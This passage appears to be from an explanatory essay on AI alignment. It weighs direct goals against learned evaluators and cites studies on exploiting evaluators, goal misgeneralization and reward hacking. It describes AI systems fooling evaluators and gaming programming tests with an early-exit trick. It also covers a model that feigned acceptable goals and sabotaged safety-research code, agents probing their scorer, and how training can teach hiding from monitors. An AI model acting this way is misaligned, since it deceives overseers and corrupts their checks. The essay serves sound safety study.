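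But the designers can also make mistakes when instilling the direct goal. If they mistake photographs of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for them a few times, it may come to aim partly at pictures of diamonds. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may one day fill the world with clear quartz. The designers would call this an exploit, but for the AI it would be a very effective way of reaching its goal. Turner's student who cares slightly too much about grades is a mild case, and errors in an AI's goal may not be mild.

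Defenders of direct goals reply that designers who use an evaluator have to get two things right instead of one. They have to make the actor aim at a high score, and they have to build an evaluator that stays accurate when the actor searches for ways to raise that score. Even if training goes exactly as planned, the AI has a reason to fool its evaluator.

The sizes of the errors matter more than their number, though, so counting the steps isn't enough to show which approach is safer. An evaluator with small errors could be safer than a direct goal that turned out badly wrong.

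Evaluators also have the advantage of letting their designers postpone some decisions. If the designers don't yet know whether they want diamonds or sapphires, the evaluator can give higher scores to plans that leave them time to decide. Some supporters of direct goals also want a little of this flexibility, because an AI that aims to help people has to find out what they want.

Turner gives a good reason to prefer a direct goal if designers can instil either kind equally well. His argument doesn't show whether they can, which depends on training methods. Many of the same tools would help in both cases. Debate between models, for example, could help designers notice that they were rewarding photographs.

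### Can the evaluator improve as it is used?

Turner's argument is most convincing for an evaluator that is built once, judges plans only by their predicted results, and has to rate every conceivable plan. A better evaluator could learn more as the range of plans grew. It could also mark a plan down for a suspicious step, such as an attempt to manipulate a supervisor, however good the predicted result. Charities that give out grants already deal with some applicants who try to get high ratings for poor projects, and they respond by improving their checks.

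Turner answers that checking a plan is easier than inventing one only if the plan's author isn't trying to fool the checker. Making both the actor and the evaluator smarter also helps the actor understand the evaluator better. He agrees that charities should strengthen their checks, because some people want status and power. But someone designing a system from scratch doesn't have to include a part that tries to fool the rest.

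The experiments with co-trained judges partly support each side because the judges learned to penalise habits they could detect, but did not learn to penalise the made-up mouse experiments.

A co-trained evaluator usually corrects a mistake in its scoring only after the actor has begun to exploit it. With an image generator, this delay results in some bad pictures during training. An AI that carries out plans in the world might do serious damage with the first bad plan that its evaluator scores highly.

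### Judging its own plans

Another objection is that every planner proposes plans and rates them, so an AI with a direct goal would contain the same conflict. Suppose the diamond AI runs thousands of factories and discovers a process that uses less energy but leaves impurities in the stones. Even a 0.001% saving would matter a lot at that scale, so the AI has a strong reason to conclude that the impure stones are still diamonds. Its search for more efficient methods is in effect also a search for weak points in its own idea of a diamond.

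An AI that aims at diamonds has a reason, when it suspects a mistake, to check its definition of a diamond or to look for a saving that leaves no doubt that the product is diamond. It might fix a minimum purity before changing anything, so that the standard can't slip a little each year. An AI that aims at a high score has no such reason, because a score given by mistake serves its aim as well as one given for a real diamond.

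Turner adds that sensible planners don't consider every possible plan. He describes an AI that thinks of five changes to its current plan and adopts the first that looks like an improvement. It can also think about which plans are worth considering and avoid lines of thought that seem likely to mislead it.

The five plans come from a trained network. If training rewarded plans that only looked good, such plans could be common among the five. Five random plans would almost never include one that fools the AI, given the earlier odds of one in a billion.

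People are a useful comparison, because they consider few plans and generally don't want to deceive themselves, yet they still join cults and adopt disastrous ideologies. Turner attributes much of this to other people who design ideas to be persuasive. His critics reply that plenty of bad ideas come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across just as many bad ideas.

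An AI that pursues a goal directly, rather than a high score from an evaluator, has no reason to seek out mistakes in its own judgement, but it can still make them. How much safer this is depends on how often an AI would come up with a disastrous plan by accident, which nobody has measured.

### When a helper supplies the training signal

A learned evaluator can also cause trouble in a system that doesn't aim at its score. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that worked on the attacks against KataGo, describes this concern in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most proposals for making advanced AI safe use helper models to train or check the main system. For each proposal, FAR.AI's researchers used their own judgement to rate how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how strong its incentive would be.

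| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation with amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive to exploit an evaluator's mistakes is strongest when the evaluator supplies the training signal. Training then favours whatever the evaluator overrates, even if the main system has no information about the evaluator. Finding these mistakes doesn't take much intelligence, since ordinary gradient descent can do it.

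Imitation learning puts less pressure on the helper because the main system only has to match human examples. The closest it comes to an exploit is copying them too closely, which is fairly harmless. But imitation stops at roughly human ability, and amplification is meant to go further. A model that imitates people answers a hard question by giving simpler ones to copies of itself, and a new model learns from the combined answer. The first model isn't rewarded for confusing its copies, but it may be able to predict their weaknesses well, and one misleading answer could spread through the rest.

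An auditing tool, such as a program that inspects a model's weights for signs of a hidden goal, gives the main system no reward. But if an expensive model fails one check, its developers will probably change the training and try again rather than throw the model away. After enough attempts, they may get a model that passes because it fools the tool, even though no training step rewarded it for that.

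Human supervisors can correct a reward model during training, but only if they notice in time that the system is exploiting it. In one well-known case, a robot hand learned to only appear to grasp an object, which fooled its human judges.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* proposes two solutions. One is to make the helpers harder to fool. Progress had been slow by early 2023, despite nearly a decade of work on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a leading method could guarantee the right answer for 77.8% of photographs if an attacker made only tiny changes to the pixels. For changes up to three times as large, though still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%. The best accuracy on unaltered photographs was 91.0%.

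The researchers gave a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. They counted it as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, which they intended as a low bar. Their hope for a solution rests partly on the history of cryptography. Codebreakers kept pace with codemakers for decades, but experts still believe that the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, is secure in practice.

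The other option is fault-tolerant alignment, or safety methods that still work when the main system can exploit its helpers. The researchers preferred this option because few people were working on it, though they said it needed more development. Their ratings suggest that a first step could be to avoid training directly on a helper's score. Limiting what the main system can learn about its helpers might also reduce the risk, although attacks often work on models the attacker has never encountered.

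The later Go experiments, in which new attackers beat every defence, give some support to the researchers' doubts about robustness. Their concern also applies to Turner's proposal for the diamond AI, because something has to decide when the AI has collected a diamond and should get its reward. If a learned model decides this, its mistakes can become part of the AI's goal. Giving the AI a direct goal may keep it from aiming for a high score from its evaluator, but training still needs a reliable evaluator.

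### What trained policies come to aim at

Training a system to get a high score from an evaluator doesn't always produce a system that aims for that score. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in a small experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and reaching it was the only source of reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

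These agents had learned from the reward without coming to aim at it, as Turner says can happen. But they hadn't learned to aim at the coin either, which supports his critics. The coin was always at the end of the track during training, so even a perfectly accurate reward didn't guarantee that they would learn the right goal.

The CoinRun agents were small networks with no information about how they were trained. A language model may have been trained on a lot of text about reward models and automatic tests, so it could learn to predict their results and act on the predictions. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) is more relevant because it studied a language model. The researchers taught the model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those tricks worked.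 One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that the tests counted as success.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that the training hadn't rewarded, such as pretending to have acceptable goals and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

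Aiming at a high test score can't explain all of this, because the sabotage earned no score. The model seems to have learned something broader from being rewarded for cheating. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. The tests were the same in both versions, so knowing which mistakes an evaluator makes isn't enough to predict what a policy trained against it will aim at.

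METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

An agent might take an interest in its scorer because it aims at a high score, or because it has learned a habit of checking how a task will be marked. Developers could try to tell which by changing what the agent believes about its scorer, as in the example of the two models and the references. They would need to keep the results out of training, because training a system against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.
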